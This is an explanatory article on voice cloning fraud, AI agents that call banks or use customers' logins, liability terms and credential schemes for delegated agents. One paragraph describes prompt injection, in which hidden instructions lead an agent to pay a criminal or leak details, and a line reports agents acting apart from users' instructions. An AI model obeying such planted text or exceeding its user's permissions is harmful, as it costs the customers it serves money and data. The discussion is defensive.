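René Repasi, the European Parliament's negotiator on the regulation, defended this shift in the Parliament's *Payment services deal*, arguing that banks which neglect their duties should carry a larger part of the cost. The usual objection is that customers who expect a refund will take less care. Britain's £100 deduction is meant to discourage that, though it is small next to a loss of £20,000, and few people who get a call from a supposedly kidnapped relative would be less careful because they expected a refund. A more serious problem is that banks may block legitimate payments because doing so is cheaper for them than paying refunds, and a customer can lose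 a house purchase as a result.

Banks also argue that they shouldn't bear the full loss from frauds that begin on a phone network or a website. The new EU text partly reflects this argument. Telephone companies would have to take measures against faked caller numbers, and an online platform that failed to remove fraudulent content it knew about might have to compensate the bank for refunding the customer. This platform liability would rarely matter when a cloned voice is used over the telephone, and the text leaves any claim by a bank against a telephone company to national law.

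Refund rules protect companies least, though companies have lost almost all of the roughly $290 million attributed to cloned voices since the start of 2024. Britain's scheme excludes all but the smallest businesses, and the EU's new refund right is for consumers only. If an employee who can make payments obeys a fake chief executive, the payment counts as authorised and the company usually bears the loss. Its bank has little financial reason to stop the transfer, except in the EU, where the new duty to suspend suspicious payments also covers companies.

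## What changes when the caller is the customer's own AI agent?

A synthetic voice on a bank's phone line used to be a strong sign of fraud, except when it came from one of the few customers who speak through a machine. It is becoming a weaker sign because customers can now have an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for them, make the call. A spoof detector can show that the caller is a machine, but not whether it is calling on the customer's behalf. There is little public evidence of how often such agents phone banks, and most of what we know concerns agents that log in to accounts online.

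### A clone asks for a refund

Around the end of 2022, Joshua Browder posted a video of software phoning Wells Fargo in a clone of his voice. Browder founded DoNotPay, a company that sells automated help with consumer disputes. According to Vice, the software asked for a refund of wire transfer fees and gave a first and last name when the employee asked. After some confusion over which fees to refund, they settled on those from the past three months, and the software got the refunds. The conversation was stilted, with long pauses while the software generated its replies.

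According to The Batch's *Your Personal Deepfaked Agent*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model handled the phone menus. Once a person answered, the open-source model GPT-J wrote the replies, and a program from Resemble AI spoke them in Browder's voice. Browder told The Batch he thought using GPT-3.5 to impersonate a human would break OpenAI's terms.

Wells Fargo checked its own recordings and said the call in the video "didn't happen the way it's presented", and that someone seemed to have edited the video to look as if a bot were talking to an employee. Browder said he had removed only his account number, and that his team had called the bank a dozen times to test the software. Vice asked for the bank's recording but doesn't report receiving it.

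Browder's video is weak evidence that a cloned voice persuaded a bank to do anything, because his earlier claims have been challenged. ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder* reports that in 2017 a freelance writer checked his figures for overturned parking tickets and found that London's public statistics did not appear to support them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later filed a complaint about DoNotPay's claims for its "robot lawyer". Browder has rejected the accusation that he overhypes his technology.

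Even if the video is genuine, it doesn't show a clone getting past speaker verification, since neither Vice nor The Batch mentions a voice check. Browder said DoNotPay planned to offer customers a choice of generic voices and let them pay extra for the software to use their own.

### Services that make the calls

Several companies now sell something similar, and the early ones dealt mainly with debt. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the start-up Cambio had begun with an AI service that negotiated with debt collectors for consumers. In April 2025, Kikoff, a credit-building company with over a million users, announced a voice agent that does the same (Kikoff, 2025). A year later it was advertising negotiations with creditors and average savings of "up to 30%", which gives a maximum but not the actual average.

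Other services will phone nearly any company. Pine's *Can an AI Call Customer Service for You?* describes an agent that works through the menus, waits on hold, argues with the employee and sends the user a summary. The agent cancels subscriptions, negotiates bills and disputes charges. The user supplies account details and authorises the agent to act, and Pine advises setting limits on what it may accept. Permission to act on an account within set limits is called delegated authority. The company receiving the call has no record of the permission or the limits unless the customer has separately told it.

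PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (November 2026) reported that an assistant called Grok Bot was calling customer service for paying subscribers and giving them live transcripts. It calls from temporary phone numbers. That would presumably cause trouble at a bank like Santander, which expects Voice ID customers to call from a registered phone.

None of this shows that agents often phone banks. The fullest account of such a call since Browder's video is in Scott (2026), in *The Inversion*, a sponsored article based on an interview with Wayne Kay of TTEC Digital, a call-centre consultancy. Kay said that Kikoff's agent called a large US bank about a customer's debt, passed the bank's standard authentication and agreed terms with an employee. The bank then asked TTEC Digital whether it had seen anything like it before.

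Kay doesn't name the bank, his account is second-hand, and his company sells workshops on the problem he describes. The article says the employee realised after the call, but Kay's remark that the employee "didn't know what to do" suggests it happened during the call. If the story is right, the bank let a machine negotiate for a customer without a rule on whether to allow this.

The article doesn't say how the agent passed authentication. Most likely it answered security questions using details the customer had given it. Like a thief, an agent passes because it has the answers. Scott (2026), in *AI Customers Are Here. Is Your Contact Center Ready to Serve Them?*, argues instead that security questions fail because they assume people forget and software doesn't, but forgetting never made the questions safer.

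When Kay described the call to a room of call-centre managers, they generally thought they would probably assume it was fraud and hang up. Such calls may already be common in some industries. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, says that AI agents make 15% to 20% of the calls to some call centres at peak times. Those centres serve other businesses, and the company doesn't say how many centres it means or whether any belong to banks.

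Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* reports that the same company also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help. As quoted, the forecast doesn't cover how many of the callers will be machines.

### Agents inside online accounts

The evidence is better for online banking. In the Axios report *Scoop*, Mills (2026) wrote on 22 October 2026 that major US banks were detecting third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. The report calls these agents unauthorised. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, but the bank had not agreed. Most banks require customers to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that "in a lot of cases" customers had handed over a username or password.

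Mills's unnamed sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents. The bank's spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements can be true, since a customer's agent isn't necessarily rogue. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting agents. Most banks have allowed, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

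Mills writes only one sentence about telephone calls, reporting that some banks have tracked agents that contact call centres or seem to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills doesn't say how many calls there were, what voices the agents used or whether their requests succeeded. Because the sentence joins the two behaviours with "or", we can't tell how many banks have received calls from agents.

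One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had got into the account by itself. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported a similar warning in June from two industry leaders, who said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

Wells Fargo has dealt with part of the problem by contract. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank updated its terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Under the clause quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, "without further verification".

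The clause applies to online, mobile and business banking, and Faisal doesn't mention telephone calls. The clause covers who pays, but not how the bank knows whose agent it is. A customer who never sent an agent could presumably still dispute a payment made by one.

### Three questions about a caller

A bank needs to know whether a caller's voice matches the customer's, whether the speaker is human, and whether the caller is authorised to do what they are asking for. Before voice cloning, a bank could usually infer the second and third from the first, because a caller who sounded like the customer was almost certainly the customer. Now nearly any combination of answers is possible. The table shows what each check should do if it works as intended.

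| Who is calling | Speaker verification: does the voice match? | Spoof detector: is the speaker human? | Is the caller authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer in person | Should accept | Should pass as live | Yes |
| A criminal with a clone of the customer's voice | May well accept | Should flag | No |
| The customer's agent, using a clone of her voice | May well accept | Should flag | Yes, within the limits she set |
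| The customer's agent, using a generic voice | Should refuse | Should flag | Yes, within the limits she set |
| The customer, speaking through a device | Should refuse a generic voice; may well accept a copy of her own | Should flag | Yes |

The criminal's clone and the agent's clone get the same results from both checks, although the bank should refuse one and may want to serve the other. Better software wouldn't separate them. Suppose the bank starts with some estimate of the odds that a synthetic caller is a criminal and not an agent. After a check gives a result R, those odds become

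new odds = old odds × P(R | criminal) / P(R | agent)

where P(R | criminal) is the chance of that result if the caller is a criminal, and P(R | agent) the chance if the caller is the customer's agent. If both use equally good clones, the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't move. The bank could in principle learn to recognise particular cloning programs, but criminals and honest services can buy the same ones.

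HSBC lets carers and other human helpers enrol their own voices. A bank can't do this for an agent with a generic voice, because criminals and thousands of other customers' agents may sound exactly the same.

Companies also disagree over what an agent is. *Anticipating the Trend*, from the debt collection company TrueAccord, describes two views within its industry. One is that the agent is an extension of the consumer, just as a company's software is an extension of the company. The other is that the agent is a third party, and a collector might not be allowed to discuss the debt with it. In its clause, Wells Fargo takes the first view for its online services, at least when deciding who is responsible. The banks that tell customers to log in themselves are closer to the second.

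### When most synthetic callers are honest

In the earlier example, a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 come from criminals using clones. Suppose that another 10,000 come from customers' own agents, and that the bank's spoof detector flags every synthetic voice and no human one. These numbers are invented.

It therefore flags 10,100 calls, and only 100 of them, or about 1%, are criminal. If c is the number of criminal clones and a the number of honest agents, the criminal share of a perfect detector's alarms is

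c / (c + a)

With no agents, that share is 100%. If agents made 100,000 of the calls, it would be 0.1%.

If the bank hung up on every flagged caller, as Kay's audience said it would, it would turn away 100 agents for each criminal it stopped. The imperfect detector in the earlier example did about as badly. Better software could have fixed that, but this detector is already perfect. If the bank used the earlier detector on these calls, catching 95% of synthetic voices and wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, it would get about 19,500 alarms, of which roughly one in 205 would be for a criminal.

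Speaker verification could help, depending on what voices the agents use. If it accepted every clone of a customer's voice and rejected every generic voice, the bank could examine only calls in which the voice is synthetic and matches the customer's voiceprint.

| Agents that use the customer's cloned voice | Synthetic calls that match the voiceprint | Criminal share of those calls |
|---|---|---|
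| All 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 2,100 | 5% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| None | 100 | 100% |

If honest agents never copied their users' voices, a synthetic voice that matched the customer's would be nearly certain proof of fraud, except when customers speak through a device. This is probably the best practical argument for giving agents generic voices. But it works only until criminals notice, because they could also call in a generic voice and claim to be the customer's agent. The bank would then have 10,100 callers who all sounded alike, with criminals again making up about 1% of them, and would need proof of permission that doesn't depend on sound.

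### Customers who already speak through a machine

For decades, some people who can't speak, or can't speak clearly enough for a stranger to understand, have used synthetic voices to make phone calls. They type or select words and a device speaks them. People with conditions such as motor neurone disease can also record their voice while they can still speak, and later use a synthetic version of it. Apple added a tool for this, Personal Voice, to the iPhone in 2023.

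The result is a voice clone, although the customer made it and has no other voice. If she enrolled in Voice ID before she lost her speech, speaker verification may still accept the clone, but a good spoof detector will reject it. A bank that adds a detector to keep out criminals could therefore lock out a disabled customer whose calls had gone through for years.

Relay services cause the opposite problem. A deaf customer, or one who can't speak, types what they want to say, and an assistant reads it to the bank and types back the reply. The voice is human, so a spoof detector should pass it, but it isn't the customer's, so speaker verification should reject it. People sometimes hang up on relay calls because they mistake them for telemarketing. Call centre staff trained to cut off odd-sounding callers will probably hang up on relay calls more often.

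Equality law gives disabled customers some protection. Britain's Equality Act requires banks to make reasonable adjustments for them. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires banks to communicate effectively with them, and its regulations require businesses to answer relay calls in the same way as other calls. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to banks' consumer services, including the methods banks use to identify people.

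These laws are best read as requiring a bank to offer customers a way to prove their identity that they can use. None of them makes a bank accept a synthetic voice as proof. On that reading, HSBC's advice that people who use speech machines should not enrol in Voice ID seems reasonable, but only if the alternative works for them. A PIN entered on the keypad would suit many, but questions that need quick answers would not work for a customer whose device takes half a minute to produce a sentence.

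A bank could also note on the customer's record that she uses a device, so that employees expect an unusual voice. But a spoof warning would then be useless for her account, and the bank would need to rely more on a check that doesn't involve speech.

The FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, proposed rules on AI in robocalls that would exempt calls made by people with speech or hearing disabilities. According to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, the exemption would cover "any technology, including artificial intelligence technologies" that helps them communicate by phone. Perkins Coie's *FCC Proposes New Rules* gives text-to-speech and speech generators as examples, and notes that telemarketing would not be exempt. The exemption would protect these callers from robocall law but would not oblige a bank to serve them.

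Who chose the words doesn't clearly separate customers who use speech devices from those who use AI agents. An agent decides what to say, and although device users can compose their own sentences, some devices now suggest whole replies that the user accepts with a tap. A bank employee can't hear whether the customer composed a reply or accepted a suggested one.

### Should an agent use the customer's voice?

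The first argument for letting an agent speak in the customer's voice is that she has agreed to it. She can already let a secretary write letters in her name, and the agent isn't stealing anything from her. She may also get better service. If employees hang up on machines, a natural, familiar voice keeps them on the line. The Batch predicted that companies would give automated customers worse service as they strengthened their defences against fraud. If they do, customers will have a reason to hide that an AI is calling.

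The bank employee has not consented, however, and will probably think he is talking to the customer. A company also has to store the clone on its computers, where a thief might steal it. If a customer has let an agent call the bank in a clone of her voice and later denies making a call, the bank has a stronger case for refusing a refund, because it can argue that the agent made that call too.

For customers who can speak, the benefit of having an agent call in their cloned voice seems too small to justify it. A generic voice can explain a disputed fee just as well, and it keeps a legitimate agent from sounding like a criminal's clone. People who have lost their speech have a stronger reason to use a cloned voice, because it is part of how they present themselves to everyone. A general ban on cloned voices would take that from them.

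### Must an agent say it is a machine?

If an AI agent discloses what it is, the bank employee can follow a procedure for agents, ask what the customer has authorised and refuse anything else. Otherwise, the employee may assume that a fluent, well-informed caller is the customer. Disclosure would also let banks count these calls, which apparently few can do now.

But a bank can't tell from a caller's declaration that it is an AI agent whether the customer authorized the call. A criminal can truthfully say he is using an AI agent and lie about who sent it. The lack of a declaration doesn't show that the caller is human either, since criminals using cloned voices will stay silent. If banks usually hang up on agents that declare themselves, services that follow the rule will lose customers to those that don't. A disclosure rule would work much better if banks first agreed to take the calls.

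Most disclosure laws cover machines that companies use to communicate with consumers, not the reverse. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes two American laws passed in 2025. New York's requires providers of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and Maine's applies to businesses that use chatbots. The FCC's proposal would require callers to tell consumers when a call is AI-generated. A bank employee who answers a customer's agent isn't a consumer under any of these measures.

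The FCC also asked whether the disclosure should include a special tone. A standard tone would suit banks because their software could recognise it and send the call to trained staff before anyone spoke. But neither a tone nor a spoken declaration would show whether the customer had given the agent permission to act.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering agents that call banks. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start of this duty. The duty protects people in general, not only consumers, so it should cover a bank employee who takes a call. It falls on the company that provides the agent, not on a customer who uses the agent for her own affairs. If the bank's automated system answers the call, there may be no person to inform.

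Providers' terms pass some legal duties on to the user. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* cover calls the assistant makes and receives and, according to PYMNTS, leave subscribers responsible for complying with recording and robocall laws. Where the law requires everyone on a call to consent to recording, an agent might have to disclose that it is recording but not that it is a machine.

Eric Nevels, who works in operations at TrueAccord, says that until a court sets a precedent, each business needs its own policy on whether an agent that doesn't identify itself as AI counts as the consumer or as a third party. If a bank chooses "third party", an employee who reads out a balance to a convincing agent may break the policy without knowing it.

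## How could a bank verify that an AI agent is authorised?

When an AI agent calls, a bank could check for a permission that the customer approved beforehand, since it can't tell from the voice whether the customer sent the agent. Banks already do something similar when a daughter manages her father's account or a budgeting app reads a customer's transactions. Card companies have started to check permissions for AI agents that shop online. No bank appears to have announced such checks for telephone calls.

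### How banks already let others act for a customer

A power of attorney is a legal document in which a customer gives a named person authority over his money. The bank checks the document and the person's identity, and deals with that person directly. In England and Wales, the attorney can give the bank a code for looking up the document on a government website, so the bank doesn't have to trust a paper copy. A customer can also use a simpler form, called a third-party mandate, to tell the bank to accept someone else's instructions on a particular account, and the helper doesn't have to sound like the customer under either arrangement.

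Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate to use their accounts online. The delegate enrols with a separate username and password, and the customer decides whether they may only view an account or also make transactions. Because the logins are separate, the bank can tell the delegate's actions from the customer's and can remove the delegate without locking out the customer. If an AI agent logs in with the customer's own password, the bank can't tell from the login which of them acted. PNC's *Digital Services Agreement* offers similar delegation, but only to businesses.

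Open banking extends the idea to software. In Britain and the EU, a customer who wants an app to read her account logs in to her bank and approves the request there. The app never sees her password. Instead, the bank gives it a token, a string of characters that works only for the approved purpose. American banks have their own versions. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, a customer selects "Connect" to link her accounts to a named outside company.

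Britain's variable recurring payments come closest to what an agent would need. The customer approves a maximum for each payment and each period, and an authorised company can make payments within those limits without asking each time. The largest British banks have had to offer this since 2022 for transfers between a customer's own accounts.

| Form of permission | Who holds it | Limits | How it ends |
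|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | A named person | Whatever the document sets, often none on amounts | The customer revokes it or dies |
| Third-party mandate | A named person | One or more accounts | The customer cancels it |
| Wells Fargo delegate | A named person with a separate login | Viewing only, or viewing and transactions | The customer or the bank removes the delegate |
| Variable recurring payment | An authorised company | An amount per payment and per period | It expires or the customer cancels it |

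All of these name a delegate, define what the delegate may do, leave a record and let the customer withdraw permission. Spending limits and expiry dates are less common, probably because banks expect customers to choose a relative they trust and will continue to trust. An AI agent's permission needs both, because the agent can make many requests in a few minutes and its provider can change the software overnight.

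Identifying an agent is also harder than identifying a person, since one company may run the same program for thousands of customers. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* calls for a "know your agent" framework, modelled on banks' identity checks on new customers. A bank would probably have to check the company that runs the agent, then give each customer's agent a separate credential.

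### A delegated call, step by step

In the following hypothetical sequence, a customer wants an agent to phone her bank, dispute a duplicate card charge and pay a plumber up to £150.

1. The customer opens the bank's app and approves the task. The screen names the agent's provider, the disputed charge, the plumber's account, the £150 limit and an expiry time of 6 pm. Her phone signs the approval, as it would sign a passkey login. This signature replaces her voice as proof that the request came from her.
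2. The bank issues a credential, a short digital record of those terms that it signs with its own key. The credential also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it can't use it without the matching private key. The bank's signature now proves that the permission is real.
3. Just before phoning, the agent contacts the bank over the internet, presents the credential and proves that it holds the private key. The bank sends back a reference number that works for one call in the next five minutes. The agent phones and enters the reference with keypad tones. This links the call to the credential, so the agent can speak in any voice.
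4. The bank's software checks that the credential is genuine and current, and an employee's screen lists what the agent may do. The employee opens the dispute. If the agent asks to change the customer's address, the employee refuses, because the list decides the matter and not how convincing the caller sounds.
5. The plumber's bill turns out to be £180. The bank holds the payment and sends the customer a request in the app that shows the recipient and the amount. Her phone's signature again does what a familiar voice might once have done.
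6. The bank records each request and its outcome. The credential expires at 6 pm, or earlier if the customer cancels it.

The £150 has to be a limit on the total. If s is what the agent has already spent, x the next payment and L the limit, the bank should pay without asking only if

s + x ≤ L

A limit on each payment alone would let the agent make ten payments of £150 and spend £1,500.

Asking the customer to approve larger payments is fairly standard advice. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), Juan Pablo Ortega of the payments company Yuno recommends a second check on large payments and says passkeys shouldn't be optional. Customers also seem to want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, according to research by PYMNTS's own survey arm cited in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

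The third step is awkward over the phone because an employee can't check a digital signature by ear. The agent therefore also needs an internet connection to the bank, and a bank that has built one may prefer to use it for the whole task. Calls would still be useful for disputes and other matters that need a person's judgement.

### Credentials for shopping agents

Card companies have made the most progress. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and it was in use by June 2026, according to Pape. It gives a registered agent a token instead of the customer's card number, which lets the card issuer recognise the agent's purchases.

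Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent signs its messages to an online shop, and the shop checks the signature to tell an approved shopping agent from an unwanted bot. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents. These purchases show that the technology works with cooperative shops and customers, but they did not test how well it resists criminals.

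American Express has built a scheme called ACE. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, ACE records what the customer wants, which merchants they prefer and how much the agent may spend, and gives the agent tokens that work only within those limits.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification, in September 2025. More than 60 organisations backed it at the time, though backing a specification takes much less work than putting it into service. Its main element is the mandate, a statement that the customer signs digitally. If she is present for the purchase, she signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The shop and the card issuer can check her signature later if she disputes the payment.

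AP2's mandate closely resembles the credential in the illustration, but it covers purchases, so a customer who sends an agent to ask about a fee has no shopping basket to sign. A bank would need similar mandates for hearing a balance, disputing a charge or changing an address.

Standards bodies started later. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. The paper focuses on agents that organisations run on their own systems. Verifying these is easier than verifying a stranger's agent that calls a bank, because one organisation controls both the agent and the system it uses. In April the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, began work on standards for agents, with AP2 as one of its starting points.

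Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks thinks shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that use of these agents may outpace consumer protections and industry standards.

The big American banks, however, let outside agents do no more than read bank accounts. The broker Charles Schwab also refuses to let agents move money, and in October 2026 it was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. Citi limits read-only access to some open-banking providers, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). A customer of these firms therefore could not complete the payment part of the illustration through an outside agent, even online.

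### Caller-ID authentication

The best-established system for checking phone calls is STIR/SHAKEN, which authenticates the number a call comes from. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, along with one of three grades. An A means the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature.

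The United States has required large phone companies to use the system on their internet-based networks since June 2021, and Canada and France have similar requirements. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided in 2024 not to require it for now. The signature is often lost when a call passes through older equipment, so a bank can't assume that an unsigned call is suspicious.

An A grade would be stronger evidence that a call came from the customer's registered phone than the displayed number is, but it wouldn't show who was speaking. A criminal who had taken over the customer's number could get an A, and so could an agent service that legitimately used its own temporary number. Phone companies can also sign a caller's name and the reason for the call, but a reason such as "calling on behalf of a customer" would still be only the caller's claim.

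| System | What it checks | Works on phone calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That a registered agent is using the card | No |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That an approved agent is visiting a shop | No |
| American Express ACE | That a purchase fits the customer's instructions | No |
| AP2 | That the customer signed the terms of a purchase | No |
| STIR/SHAKEN | That the caller may use the number | Yes |

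No single system both covers phone calls and checks a customer's permission, so a bank would have to combine one that authenticates calls with one that checks permission. This seems technically feasible. AuthentiCall, which Reaves, Blue and colleagues built in 2017, used an internet connection to authenticate both ends of an ordinary phone call, and added at most 1.4 seconds to call setup. It was a research prototype for calls between people, but an agent's credential could travel over the same kind of connection. The larger obstacle is probably that banks, phone companies and agent providers would have to agree on one format, and most banks are not yet willing to let outside agents do much.

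### What a valid credential can't prove

A credential shows that the customer approved something, but not that she understood it or that nobody was misleading her. A criminal posing as the bank's fraud team could persuade a customer to approve his AI agent, perhaps by telling her that it would protect her account. Older customers may be especially exposed. The Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve, warns that they often have substantial savings they can access online, and may know less about scams that use AI.

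This could be worse than tricking her into one payment, because a permission can be used repeatedly. An agent with a limit of £150 a day for 30 days could take £4,500. A bank could reduce the danger by allowing only short permissions at first and delaying a new agent's first payment. It could also show the worst case on the approval screen, because "This agent can spend up to £4,500" is much easier to understand than a daily limit.

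Someone can also mislead the agent. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read, a weakness known as prompt injection. An agent that reads a false invoice might try to pay a criminal, and one that takes a call from a supposed bank employee might give away the customer's details. The agent's credential would still be valid and its signature genuine.

The defence is to make the permission so narrow that a misled agent can do little harm. If the customer approved payments only to one plumber's account, the bank will refuse to pay any other, whatever the agent has read, but if she approved "pay my bills, up to £1,000", the bank cannot tell a false bill from a real one. Narrow permissions are less convenient, and a customer who has to approve every recipient may see little reason to use an agent. Payment limits also don't protect information that the agent has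 already received and can repeat to someone else.

Another way to limit the damage is to give agents a separate account with spending limits and an off switch, as Pape says the American broker Robinhood does. A misled agent can then lose only what the customer has put in that account, but the customer bears the risk.

A stolen phone is a problem for any system that authenticates customers by their device instead of their voice. The thief still has to unlock the key that signs approvals, but some thieves watch people type their PINs before stealing their phones. The customer also has to cancel her agents' permissions without the phone she would normally use, so if she calls the bank, it again has only security questions and her voice to identify her.

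A bank can make an agent's permissions much easier to cancel than to grant. The customer loses some convenience if an impostor's call gets her agent suspended, but she may lose her savings if it gets one authorised. A voice match, or even a few security questions, might therefore be enough to suspend an agent, while restoring it could require a new approval on a registered device or a visit to a branch.

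Some customers can't use the app, and they may include the people who would benefit most from an agent that waits on hold and argues for them. A bank could set up their permissions in a branch, or give them a small device that generates codes. A relative with power of attorney could also approve an agent for the customer. Wells Fargo already has tools that may let one delegate appoint another. If a relative appointed an AI agent, the bank would need to record each appointment and cancel the agent's permission when the relative's authority ended.

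### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

American banks have begun to cover AI agents in their contracts before agreeing on how to verify an agent. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi treats whatever it does as authorised by her, even if it goes against her instructions. The customer also has to monitor the agent, and Citi has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority.

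Under Citi's terms, if the login a customer gave to an agent leaks to other people, the bank treats their actions as authorised too. A customer could therefore be held responsible for a thief's actions because the company behind her agent had poor security. This section of the terms does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

PNC and Citizens have reportedly done much the same. According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post relaying a TechCrunch report of 18 November, PNC changed its terms that day and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning. The post also says that JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October, and that the banks don't intend to reverse agents' transactions, even mistaken ones. It doesn't quote PNC's or Citizens' terms, so they may be milder than Citi's, particularly on leaked logins.

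Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises the bank's November clause in softer language. Requests made through an AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own, and the bank reserves the right to block some tools.

Some contracts made customers responsible for services acting on their behalf before AI agents existed. A sample clause on Law Insider, a database of contracts, treats any service that downloads account data as the customer's agent and holds the customer responsible if the service misuses her login. Wells Fargo already treats a human delegate's transactions as authorised, including ones that the customer "did not want or intend". But human delegates get separate logins and limits that the bank enforces. The bank's summary of its new terms mentions neither for AI tools, so customers may be liable for an AI tool's transactions without the protection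 of those controls.

#### The banks' reasons

Citi's spokesperson, quoted by Inteligencia, said the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". The concern is fair, because a bank that sees a correct password can't tell whether the agent is following the customer's instructions, and it has no control over the company that runs the agent. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that unrestricted access by outside agents would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks, according to Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*.

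Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank is limiting AI agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it is working with agent providers so customers can trace money an agent has moved.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu notes that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit customers but cost banks money. JPMorgan is building its own service for moving spare cash, according to PYMNTS. The security concerns are real, but a bank that exempts its own AI tools from its liability terms, or blocks rivals from doing what its own service does, gives people reason to suspect that security isn't its only motive.

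#### The objections

The main objection is that the customer can't judge the risk she is accepting. She can't inspect an agent provider's security or predict when a language model will misread an invoice. The bank is much better placed to notice unusual payments, but it has less reason to look for them if it bears none of the loss.

American law gives the banks some support. Regulation E generally doesn't protect a customer against transfers by someone she gave her card or login to, even if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a court treated an AI agent like a person, the customer would often bear the cost of its mistakes, whatever her contract said.

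Citi's clause on leaked logins looks weaker. If a thief steals a login from an agent company, the customer can argue that the thief's transfers were unauthorised because he didn't get the login from her, and a bank can't legally remove her protection by contract. Citi makes an exception for "applicable law" in the sentence about agents that exceed their authority, but not in the one about leaks. The law would override the leak clause even without that exception, but a customer who had read only the contract might never make a claim.

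No court seems to have settled these questions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, worried publicly in June 2026 about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators had started to look at banks' terms. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

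American Express is extending purchase protection to transactions that AI agents carry out, according to Tearsheet. In Britain, Chase's *App Licence Agreement* forbids customers from sharing their login details with an AI agent, but allows access by a third party authorised under the account terms and the law. This steers customers towards regulated open-banking services, which don't need their passwords.

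Credentials would make it easier to divide losses fairly. If an agent paid the plumber £150 for work he never did, the customer would have approved that payment and could reasonably bear the loss or pursue the agent's provider. If the bank let the agent pay £1,500, it would have ignored a limit it had issued and should refund the excess. With a shared password, the bank has no record of what the customer allowed, so nobody can distinguish the two cases.

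Even the new contracts don't settle this for phone calls. Citi's section covers agents that use its website or app, but not one that phones the bank and answers security questions. A customer who disputed what such an agent agreed to would have to rely on her other account terms and the general law.
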